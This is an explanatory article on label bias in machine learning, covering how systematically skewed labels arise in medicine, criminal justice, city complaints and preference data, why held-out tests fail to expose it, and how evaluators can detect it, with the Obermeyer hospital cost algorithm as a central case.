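# Label bias in machine learning: how skewed labels arise, shape models and can be detected

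## What a biased label is and how it differs from random error

Label bias is consistent error in the answers from which a machine-learning model learns. To train most such models, developers collect past cases, attach to each one the answer they want the model to give, called the label, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. A chest X-ray might carry the label "pneumonia", a loan "repaid", and a defendant's file "rearrested within two years". If doctors overlook a disease more often in women than in men, the labels are biased, and a model that matches them well will also overlook the disease more often in women.

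The target, written Y, is what a model's developers want it to predict or pursue, such as illness, criminal behaviour or the quality of an answer. The label, written Y′ when it may differ from the target, is the recorded value that the model learns to reproduce. Often nobody has recorded the target, so developers choose a proxy label, such as arrest for crime or medical cost for medical need. In hiring, for example, success in a job is hard to define, and employers mostly observe it only for the people they hired. Developers therefore commonly use past hiring decisions or evaluators' ratings as the label instead (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*).

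Even labels that look like plain measurements can be biased. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations for medical data, warns that labels can be biased whether they come from expert judgement, proxy variables, instrument readings, the output of another algorithm or objective measurements such as height.

The JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant, or varies predictably, across repeated measurements, and the remainder is random error. The JCGM reserves the term "measurement bias" for an estimate of the systematic error, but in machine learning the term usually means the systematic error itself. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate the difference between systematic and random error with height. If a person's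 height is measured many times with an unbiased ruler, the average approaches the true height. On dating profiles, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so an average over even a million profiles would still be too high and would exaggerate the difference between the sexes.

Label bias is measurement bias in the label, meaning that errors tend in one direction for some group or kind of case, whereas random label noise has no such tendency for any group or kind of case. Researchers differ in how broadly they use the term. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) focuses on errors that differ between demographic subgroups, while *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) includes any systematic measurement error in the outcome. The broader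 sense is more useful because labels can systematically miss mild illness, or crimes that victims seldom report, even when the errors don't differ between demographic groups.

### Two groups with the same true rate

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and 200 people in each group have a disease. The label is a diagnosis in the medical record. Doctors catch 90% of the cases in group A and 60% in group B, and they never diagnose a healthy person. The records show 180 cases in A and 120 in B. Now suppose instead that a clerical fault flips one label in ten, regardless of the patient or the original label.

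| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Recorded rate when doctors catch 90% of cases in A and 60% in B | 18% | 12% |
| Recorded rate after a random 10% flip | 26% | 26% |

The first kind of error has created a difference of six percentage points between groups that do not differ. Collecting more records of the same sort makes the wrong figure look more certain. With 100 people per group and these recorded rates, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 16 points, so an analyst could not rule out that the groups are equal. With 1,000 per group, the interval is roughly 3 to 9 points, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the groups differ. With 100,000, it is 5.7 to 6.3. Random errors shrink as a study grows, but systematic errors would be present "even in an infinitely large study", as More, Bampidis and colleagues (2024) write in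 *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*.

The random flip also distorts the recorded rate. In each group, it removes 20 of the 200 true cases and adds 80 of the 800 healthy people, which makes the rate six points too high. This matters to anyone who needs the absolute rate, but sicker kinds of patient still rank above healthier ones. A person whose true probability of illness is p gets a positive label with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, which rises with p. Differences shrink by a fifth, so true rates of 20% and 40% would become 26% and 42%.

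Epidemiologists knew both patterns long before machine learning researchers studied them. They call misclassification non-differential when the chance of a wrong record is the same in the groups being compared, and differential when it is not. According to More and colleagues, non-differential misclassification usually pulls an estimated effect towards zero, while differential misclassification can push it in either direction. In *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, a study of the difference between two proportions, Goldberg (1975) traced most of the distortion to false positives, and in particular to unequal false-positive rates. The example makes that plausible. A 30-point difference in the share of sick people doctors catch produced a six-point gap, but a difference of only 7.5 points in the false-positive rate would do the same, because there are four healthy people for every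 sick one.

The idea then entered machine learning largely through research on fairness. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) describes unseen true labels and observed labels that stay as close to them as possible while containing a certain amount of bias. A well-meaning but prejudiced assessor might produce such labels. Jacobs and Wallach brought in measurement theory from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to infer things like socioeconomic status from income or occupation.

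### What a predictor learns from such labels

A predictor is a model that outputs a score or a class for a case. Developers train it by penalising the distance between its outputs and the labels. If 100 patients have identical recorded inputs and 12 of them have a positive label, the predictor must give them all the same score. The score with the smallest total squared error is 0.12, the average of their labels. The logarithmic penalty common in classification has the same optimum. Under either penalty, the best achievable predictor therefore outputs E[Y′|X] for each case, the average label among cases with inputs X.

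Y does not appear in that expression. If the inputs reveal a patient's group and nothing else about the disease, a perfect learner with unlimited data would predict 18% for members of group A and 12% for members of group B. If the inputs contained no information about the group, the same learner would predict 15% for everyone.

Label errors do less harm when a model only has to name the most likely class. In experiments on handwritten digits, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) added 20 noisy labels for every clean one. The networks still learned to recognise the digits, even when the false labels clustered on particular wrong digits, as long as the correct label remained the most common by a small margin. Label bias can remove that margin for one group but not for another. If two patients each have a 70% chance of illness, but the one in group A has a 63% chance of a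 positive label and the one in group B has a 42% chance, a predictor that names the more likely class would call the first patient sick and the second healthy.

Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, compared random and consistent label errors. They distorted the outlines that served as labels for brain tumours on MRI scans, trained four networks on them, and scored the networks' outlines by their overlap with the reference outlines. Random warping, even at a strength they considered unrealistic, lowered the score by between 4% and 6%. Shifting every outline by five pixels in a consistent direction lowered it by about 10%, and a 30-pixel shift lowered it by about 53% for three of the networks.

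The contrast in this comparison is probably starker than it would be with real annotators. The random warps changed each time a network saw an image, so the errors had many chances to cancel out within a single scan, while a human annotator usually draws an outline once and the mistake stays. Consistent errors also did not always cause severe damage. When Vorontsov and Kadoury cut the left side off every tumour outline, performance fell by only 5% to 8%.

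### Why a held-out test does not expose the error

Developers normally test a predictor on cases held out from training. If the held-out labels came from the same process as the training labels, they are biased in the same direction, and a predictor scores higher for reproducing that bias.

In the example, suppose one predictor gives a risk of illness of 18% for group A and 12% for group B, while another gives everyone 20%, the true rate. Measured against the recorded diagnoses, the first has the lower mean squared error (0.127 versus 0.130), so the developer keeps it. But it is the worse predictor of actual illness, with an error of 0.163 versus 0.160. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) describes this fault as "undetectable" when the test set has the same systematic errors as the training data.

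A better accuracy metric would not solve this problem, because the recorded labels alone cannot show which explanation is right. A recorded rate of 12% is equally consistent with a true rate of 20% of which doctors catch 60%, a true rate of 30% of which they catch 40%, and a group that really has less of the disease and is diagnosed perfectly. Telling these apart requires either outside knowledge of how the labels were produced or a reference label, which is a more trustworthy measurement of the target that is usually available only for a small sample.

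Adding an input to a model can improve its score on biased labels while making its predictions of the true outcome worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated a model that uses past arrests to predict future arrests, as a proxy for future offending. Adding a person's neighbourhood improved the prediction of arrests every time, but it made the prediction of offending worse when neighbourhood had little to do with behaviour. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to build up that record. The model nevertheless rates that person as the greater risk.

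Random errors in test labels can make a model look worse than it is, whereas biased labels can make it look better. If a tenth of the labels are flipped at random, a model that is right about every patient scores only 90% accuracy. Petersen and colleagues warn about this effect and add that comparisons between groups are misleading if one group's labels are noisier.

### Too few examples and faulty inputs

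Label bias is easy to confuse with other reasons why a model performs badly for one group. The best known is that the training data has too few examples from the group, so the model never learns that group's particular patterns. Adding more examples can fix that problem but does not fix biased labels.

In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) introduced underrepresentation and label bias separately into the training data of seven datasets and left the test data unchanged. They measured the gap between groups in the share of positive cases that a model correctly identifies. On a collection of chest X-rays, the gap started at 0.01. Removing all women from the training set raised it to 0.06. Changing 20% of women's positive labels to negative instead raised it to 0.09, and changing all of their positive labels raised it to 0.48. In census data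 on income, removing 80% of the women raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.09, while keeping them all but changing 20% of their positive labels to negative raised it to 0.21.

The pattern did not hold on the COMPAS data about reoffending, where neither intervention made a significant difference. The test labels were "unbiased" only in that nobody had tampered with them, so they kept any bias in the original datasets. Even so, the results count against assuming that every gap between groups comes from a shortage of data.

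Errors in a model's inputs are a separate problem. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, vary in accuracy with skin characteristics. In *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026) classify this as measurement bias, and labelling bias as the type of measurement bias that affects outcomes. Whether the oximeter's error is also label bias depends on how the model uses the reading. If the reading is one input to a model that predicts death, the error gives the model worse information about some patients, and testing against accurate death records will show how much this reduces accuracy for each group. If a developer instead trains a model to predict the reading itself, as a stand-in for blood oxygen, the same error is label bias, and testing against those readings won't reveal it.

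Inputs can also be less informative for one group even when no device is at fault. Petersen and colleagues discuss chest X-ray models that did worse on women than on men for some diseases, even when trained only on women. They suggest this might be because breast tissue obscures part of the image. If so, better labels would not close the gap.

### Outcome labels and preference labels

The labels discussed so far are outcome labels, which record what happened to a person or what a professional concluded, such as a diagnosis, an arrest or an admission score. A predictor trained on them outputs a risk or a class.

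Language models also learn from preference labels. A rater, human or machine, reads two answers to the same question, and the label records which one the rater judged better. The label stands in for the target, which is the quality of the answers. Raters cannot judge every answer a language model might write, so developers use the labels to train a reward model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Further training then steers the language model towards answers with high scores.

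In a common reward model design, if the first of two answers scores d higher than the second, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−d). If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a reward model that fits their votes perfectly scores the longer answer about 0.41 higher. That difference would match held-out votes from the same raters, just as the 12% matched the held-out diagnoses. Unlike in the disease example, the scores are then used to train a language model to write whatever scores well, including longer answers.

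## Stating the target and choosing a label for it

An evaluator cannot tell from recorded labels alone whether they are biased, so they have to start from what the model is for. They first write down the target, the labels that could stand in for it, and the assumption linking each label to the target. Jacobs and Wallach observe that computer scientists tend to confuse a measurement with the thing it measures, which makes a mismatch between the two hard to notice.

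*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a common pair of target and label, in which a lender cares about creditworthiness but its model predicts loan default. Default is a fair stand-in for creditworthiness only if equally reliable borrowers default equally often. Writing this assumption down lets people dispute it, for example by pointing out that it will be false if lenders charge one group higher interest.

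The statement should also name the decision the model will inform, because that decision can change both the target and the label. Guerdan and colleagues point out that medical treatment affects a patient's health as well as the cost of their care. "Health next year" is therefore ambiguous unless the statement specifies whether the patient receives the treatment.

Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, also begin by defining what a model predicts and how people should use it. They then ask whether the predicted quantity is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. They checked four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and found cause for concern on this point in all of them. Readmission measures how much care people use, which depends on insurance, local hospitals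 and willingness to seek care as well as on illness. But the hospital in their scenario wanted to reduce readmissions, so readmission was the target itself. It would be a doubtful proxy only if the hospital treated the scores as a ranking of who needs care most.

Listing several candidate labels helps because the obvious one may not be the best. For knee disease, the standard label is a radiologist's grade of the X-ray, but a developer could also use the pain that patients report. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Pierson and colleagues, who trained a model to predict pain from X-rays. The model's severity scores accounted for substantially more of the racial disparity in pain than the radiologists' grades did.

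### Questions to ask of a candidate label

Social scientists judge a measurement by its reliability and its validity. Reliability means that similar inputs give similar outputs. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience whom a model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Validity means that the measurement captures what it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven kinds, each with a question for an evaluator to ask.

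| Kind of validity | Question for the evaluator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | If income stands in for socioeconomic status, a chief executive should rank above a barista. |
| Content | Does the label cover all of the target and nothing else? | Income misses wealth, so a rich artist with low earnings ranks too low. |
| Convergent | Does the label agree with well-validated measures of the same target? | One teacher got a low score from a model but excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
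| Discriminant | Does the label track something else more closely than it should? | A measure of socioeconomic status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect. |
| Predictive | Does the label predict related facts that nobody used to construct it? | Measurements of height should partly predict weight. |
| Hypothesis | Does the label support what researchers have good reason to believe about the target? | People with lower socioeconomic status should tend to have worse health. |
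| Consequential | What happens to people when someone acts on the label? | A kitchen counter set by standing height may be useless to someone in a wheelchair. |

Content validity also requires the developers to say which meaning of the target they intend. "Patient benefit" could mean a longer life, fewer crises or less pain. Convergent validity needs particular care because agreement with a poorly validated measure can give "a false sense of security". Two models that both use cost as a proxy for need will probably agree, but their agreement isn't evidence that either one measures need.

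Jacobs and Wallach treat a label's validity as a matter of degree. To check for label bias, an evaluator should assess validity separately for each group, because a label can follow the target closely across the whole population and still be too low for some groups.

### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

The standard example of a badly chosen label comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial algorithm with access to its inner workings. Health systems in the United States used it to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

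These programmes are expensive, so health systems want to enrol the patients who will benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate because it is the difference between a patient's health with the programme and without it. Health systems therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The algorithm's developers then used cost as a proxy for need, training the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

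Cost was an understandable choice because insurance claims record it well, sicker patients cost more on average, and the programmes exist partly to save money. It was also the industry norm. The Society of Actuaries measured the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

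The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a developer who checked its scores against the label would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

However, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, as well as higher cholesterol.

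The two results fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The difference was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport and childcare, along with distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Because of this gap in spending, predicting cost more accurately does not correct the error about health.

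The researchers used a simulation to estimate the effect on selection. They compared the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

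The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation, not from a model trained on a better label. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a real model would need to predict. It also moved places only from White patients to Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of changing the label in a separate experiment. They trained three new models in the same way, again without race, on a random two-thirds of the data. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospitalisations), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then looked at the top 3% of scores in the remaining third.

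| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing total cost with chronic conditions as the label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, but the selected patients accounted for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%. The three models had fairly similar performance by the usual measures, and a developer could have defended any of them.

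Doctors did little to correct the skew when they reviewed the scores. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each score band would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to change the label to an index that combined health with cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Part of this reduction probably followed from the choice of measure, because the new label included health and the researchers also judged the result by health.

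### Comparing a second measure at equal scores

The same check works for other predictors. An evaluator takes cases with nearly the same score and compares the groups on the label and on a second measure of the target that was not used in training. If the label is equal across groups but the second measure is not, the two measures are related differently in each group, and at least one of them is biased. If both differ, the model may have poor inputs for one group, so the evaluator cannot yet conclude that the label is biased.

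Groups have to be compared at equal scores because they can differ in need. If 18% of a programme's patients are Black, the selection could be fair or unfair, depending on how illness is distributed in the population. Equal scores mean equal predicted need, so a consistent difference in illness between groups with the same score contradicts the prediction.

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that Obermeyer later urged manufacturers to audit their products before they reach patients. The choice of measure matters in such an audit, because this algorithm would have passed if its scores had been compared only with cost.

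Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out what an evaluator can infer from the test. They begin with a proxy that the target causes, as illness causes medical spending. Such a proxy is unbiased if, given the target, it does not depend on the group. With G for the group, the condition is

P(Y′ | Y, G) = P(Y′ | Y).

The diagnoses in the earlier example fail this condition, because doctors caught 90% of cases in group A and 60% in group B. The clerical fault that flipped one label in ten satisfies it, because it affected both groups equally. Medical cost fails it if the number of chronic illnesses is a fair measure of how ill someone is, because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less than care for White patients with the same number.

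A little algebra shows why the test works. Suppose that a sick person gets a positive label with probability c and a healthy person with probability f, whatever their group or score. If a share p of the people in a group at some score are sick, the average label among them is

f + (c − f)p.

The difference between two groups' average labels is therefore (c − f) times the difference between their true rates of illness. For the clerical fault, c is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so it shrank differences by only a fifth. If c is 0.55 and f is 0.45, a 10-point difference in illness shrinks to one point in the labels, which an evaluator could easily miss in a small sample.

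When an unbiased second measure shows a gap between groups, the target has a gap too. When it shows none, the evaluator can conclude that the groups are equal only if the measure is informative enough and the sample is large enough. In simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues, a model trained on a biased proxy looked fair when they tested it against that proxy, but unfair when they tested it against the target and two unbiased proxies. The gap was smaller on the noisier unbiased proxy.

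If c differs between groups, the same pattern appears as in the hospital. Suppose that 18% of the people with a certain score in each group have a diagnosis. With the diagnosis rates from the earlier example, the true rates of illness at that score are 20% in A and 30% in B. The predictor is perfectly calibrated to the diagnoses, meaning that its scores match how often diagnoses occur in each group, but it understates illness in both groups, and more so in B.

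### When the label comes before the target

Some proxies precede the target and help to cause it. A developer who wants to predict kidney damage ten years from now might train a model on next year's blood sugar, because poorly controlled blood sugar can damage the kidneys. For a proxy of this kind, the condition runs the other way:

P(Y | Y′, G) = P(Y | Y′).

Blood sugar is an unbiased label for kidney damage only if patients with the same blood sugar face the same risk of kidney damage, whatever their group. If one group gets worse treatment after the test, the label is biased even if every blood test is accurate. Medical researchers who judge a treatment by a short-term outcome in place of a long-term one similarly assume that the long-term outcome is independent of the treatment once the short-term outcome is known.

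What an evaluator can infer from a second measure also depends on whether it is a cause or an effect of the target. If both groups have the same share of patients with poorly controlled blood sugar at a given score, and the proxy is unbiased, their rates of kidney damage will also be equal. But a difference in blood sugar shows a difference in kidney damage only if blood sugar has enough influence on the outcome. An evaluator should therefore write down whether the measure is a cause or an effect before using it.

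Developers who trust the wrong label can also cause harm when they try to make a model fairer. Mhasawade and colleagues trained a model to predict cost on the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. When the model did not use race, White patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same score, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who trusted cost as the label would want to close the cost gap. Adding race as an input closed it at the 55th percentile, the threshold for a doctor's review, but also widened the gap in chronic conditions. The model could now use race directly to predict lower spending on Black patients. Neighbourhood similarly made predictions of offending worse in the simulation by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues.

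### When the second measure is biased too

The test depends on a second measure whose errors do not differ by group. Suppose patients with the same score average four chronic conditions in group A and five in group B. If doctors record 90% of the conditions in A but only 72% in B, both groups average 3.6 recorded conditions and the gap disappears. If doctors record only 60% in B, its recorded average is 3.0, and group B looks healthier than group A.

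The hospital study counted chronic conditions from diagnoses in medical records, so the counts also depended on access to care. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap was larger than one condition, and the finding of bias stands. The finding would be in doubt only if the records overstated illness in Black patients relative to White patients. The laboratory results make that unlikely, because a blood test does not depend on a doctor's opinion of the patient, although a result exists only if someone ordered the test.

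A useful second measure comes from a different process than the label. Spending, diagnoses and blood tests can all be wrong, but partly for different reasons, so a gap that appears in both diagnoses and blood tests is more convincing than one that appears in two measures of spending. Choosing a second measure still requires a judgement about how people produced the data. Mhasawade and colleagues' method needs at least one unbiased proxy for health, and they assume that chronic conditions are one. They leave open whether anyone could identify a biased label without such a proxy.

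### Whether cost was the target all along

A hospital manager could reply that the algorithm had no label bias. The programme was partly meant to save money, patients with the highest future costs offer the largest potential savings, and the algorithm predicted those costs about equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice and accept that the scores show little sign of bias when judged against it.

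Their answer depends on the algorithm's stated goal, which was to predict complex health needs so that a programme could manage them. Given that goal, cost is a proxy and the gap in chronic conditions is an error. If a health system's stated goal were instead to contain spending, cost would be much closer to the target, and the same gap would be a consequence of the policy. The health system would then have to defend giving sicker patients lower priority because it had spent less on them.

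Total cost looks like the wrong label even when the goal is to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mainly by preventing medical crises, so it can reduce avoidable spending on emergency visits and hospitalisations, but it increases spending on things like primary care and help at home. The model trained on avoidable cost captured 21.5% of that avoidable spending in its top 3% of patients, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost, and the group it selected was 21.0% Black instead of 14.1%.

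A stronger objection from the manager would be that need is also a proxy. The programme aims to benefit patients, and the sickest do not necessarily gain the most from extra appointments. Some may be too ill for the programme to help much, while others may already have excellent care. The experiments show that using a different label identifies sicker patients, but they do not measure whether those patients benefit more. An evaluator should record the assumption that they do separately, because fixing the link between cost and need does not address it.

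Adebamowo and colleagues argue that even a statistically valid proxy can be unacceptable. They want reviewers to ask whether a quantity is ethically appropriate to pursue, as well as testing whether the measure captures it. The hospital algorithm is a weak example for this argument. They say the model would have passed a conventional evaluation because cost is a good measure of how much care people use. But the algorithm's stated goal concerned need, and cost does badly as a measure of need on several of Jacobs and Wallach's questions. It fails on content validity because it mixes illness with access to care, and on predictive validity because the same cost corresponds to different levels of health in Black and White patients. Jacobs and Wallach also ask about a measure's consequences, which addresses some of the ethical concerns that Adebamowo and colleagues describe as missing.

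Their argument applies better to a health system that openly aims to contain spending. Cost could pass every statistical test there, and an ethics committee could still object that the aim disadvantages people who already struggle to get care. Adebamowo and colleagues would require whoever proposes a use to justify it. They also want reviewers to have options between approval and rejection, such as restricting a claim when the data support only a narrower one. A review board could then let a hospital use a cost model to forecast its budget but bar it from using the same scores to rank patients by need.

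## How recorded outcomes become skewed

After choosing a candidate label, an evaluator needs to trace how events get recorded and which ones never do. An event enters an institution's records when somebody notices it, acts on it and writes it down. As with the missed diagnoses in groups A and B, comparisons are skewed when the share of real events that gets recorded differs between groups, and the error can be in the opposite direction from what people expect.

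### Unequal detection

Courts in the United States use risk assessment tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Developers train these tools on new arrests, because nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes. Racial minorities tend to face a higher risk of arrest for offences that police seek out, such as drug and traffic offences. Researchers who check the tools have therefore favoured arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion. Victim surveys seemed to support this choice, since the racial mix of violent offenders in the surveys roughly matches the mix among people arrested.

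In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept those with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White, and calculated the share that ended in an arrest.

| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
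|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| All of these | 56% | 42% |

Among incidents known to the police, arrests understate violent offending by Black people relative to White people. People usually suspect the opposite bias in arrest data.

Most of the gap comes from where the offences took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates within each area, but pooling the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures. The city's arrest rate was 20%, against 43% in the rest of the state, and it accounted for 36% of the state's simple assaults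 by Black offenders but only 2% of those by White offenders.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why arrest rates are lower where more offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help. The data contain too little information about cooperation to distinguish between these explanations. Agencies may also differ in how they record crimes. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each incident, the size and sometimes the direction of the estimated effect of the offender's race depended on which crimes they included.

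A person who commits a simple assault in Nashville has about a 54% chance of getting a positive label, compared with about 26% for a person who commits one in Memphis. A risk tool trained on arrests from both cities would score people like the Memphis offender as lower risk. A developer who assumed that arrests always overstate offending by Black people might then adjust the scores in the wrong direction.

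These figures cover only crimes that police knew about. In 2019, victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police, and reporting is generally more common when the victim is Black. This could explain why the victim surveys look reassuring. If police learned of 40% of offences by White people and 53% of offences by Black people, then at the arrest rates above, about 22% of offences by each group would lead to an arrest. Even then, the label would be badly skewed between cities and between types of crime. An evaluator therefore needs to ask what share of real events is recorded, and at which step the rest are lost, for each place and offence as well as for each group.

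### Unequal access and recording

Some records begin only when a person seeks help. A patient has to see a doctor before anyone can diagnose a disease, so people with less access to care will have more illness that never appears in their records.

*Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* (Tran, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared diagnoses among 97,403 older patients of UCLA Health in Los Angeles with the rates expected from earlier studies. Those studies followed groups of people over time and assessed them for dementia in person.

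| Group | Expected rate of Alzheimer's disease | Recorded rate | Recorded as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | 4.3% | 43% |
| Black | 18.6% | 5.8% | 31% |
| Latino | 14% | 4.3% | 31% |
| East Asian | 7.4% | 3.9% | 53% |

On these figures, a model trained on the diagnoses would predict the same risk for Latino and White patients, although the expected rate is 40% higher for Latino patients.

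The comparison is rough because the expected rates come from a different population than UCLA's patients. Tran and colleagues also counted patients whose records contained other diagnoses or medicines that suggest Alzheimer's disease. Including them raised the rates to between 18% and 22% in all four groups. By that count, 23% of cases among White patients and 27% among Black patients had a formal diagnosis, so the racial gap in under-diagnosis disappears.

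This second count exceeds the expected rate in every group, so it probably includes people with other conditions. It also comes from the same medical records, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor is unlikely to have either a diagnosis or a prescription. Claims data from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, offer some independent support for a racial gap in diagnosis. Black Americans are almost twice as likely as White Americans to have Alzheimer's disease, but only 34% more likely to have a diagnosis in the claims. The evidence that doctors miss many cases is therefore strong, but the size of the difference between groups at UCLA remains uncertain.

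Poor access to health care can also change which cases enter the record. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) models diabetes as a condition that varies in severity, and assumes that uninsured people need more severe symptoms than insured people to get a diagnosis. If that is right, the missing cases are mostly mild, and a model trained on the diagnoses will have trouble recognising early diabetes in uninsured people.

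Complaints to a city government have the same weakness. New Yorkers can report potholes, rats and other problems through the city's 311 service. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) compared 9.6 million of these reports with about a million city inspections from 2021 to 2023. The study excluded inspections that seemed to respond to a complaint, since those would have carried over the bias in reporting. For rats, it kept only inspections in which officials worked through an area block by block.

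A model trained only on complaints predicted later complaints fairly well (correlation 0.54) but predicted inspectors' ratings poorly (0.10). A model trained on both complaints and inspections did worse on complaints (0.24) and much better on ratings (0.53). Much of that improvement came from having earlier inspection results. Complaints helped predict the ratings for rats but were nearly useless for the other four types of inspection, which included streets and parks.

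Balachandar and colleagues also found that, where inspectors rated conditions the same, residents made more reports in areas that were richer, more densely populated, more educated, older or whiter. A city that sent repair crews where complaints were most common would therefore tend to favour those areas.

Most cities do not inspect everything, but duplicate reports of the same problem can help them estimate how often problems go unreported. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes a method by Liu and colleagues that uses the rate at which these duplicates arrive. Once one person has reported a fallen tree, analysts know the tree is there, so the speed of further reports shows how readily people in that area complain. Suppose duplicates arrive on average every two days in one neighbourhood and every ten days in another. If reports arrive independently at these rates and a problem lasts ten days,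 the chance that anyone reports it is about 99% in the first neighbourhood and 63% in the second. The calculation assumes that a first report doesn't discourage others.

For records of this kind, the evaluator should ask whether the same illness or pothole would have produced the same entry for a different person or on a different street. Answering that requires a measurement that doesn't depend on anyone coming forward, such as a scheduled inspection or a study that examines every participant.

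### Outcomes seen only for some people

In other cases, an earlier decision determines whether the outcome can happen. If a judge detains a defendant, the court does not learn whether they would have returned for trial. Similarly, a bank sees repayment only on loans it makes, and an employer sees job performance only for people it hires. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of those released miss their court date. The observed rate is 20%, but nobody knows what the other 400 would have done. The rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 12%, if all of them would have appeared, to 52%, if none would have.

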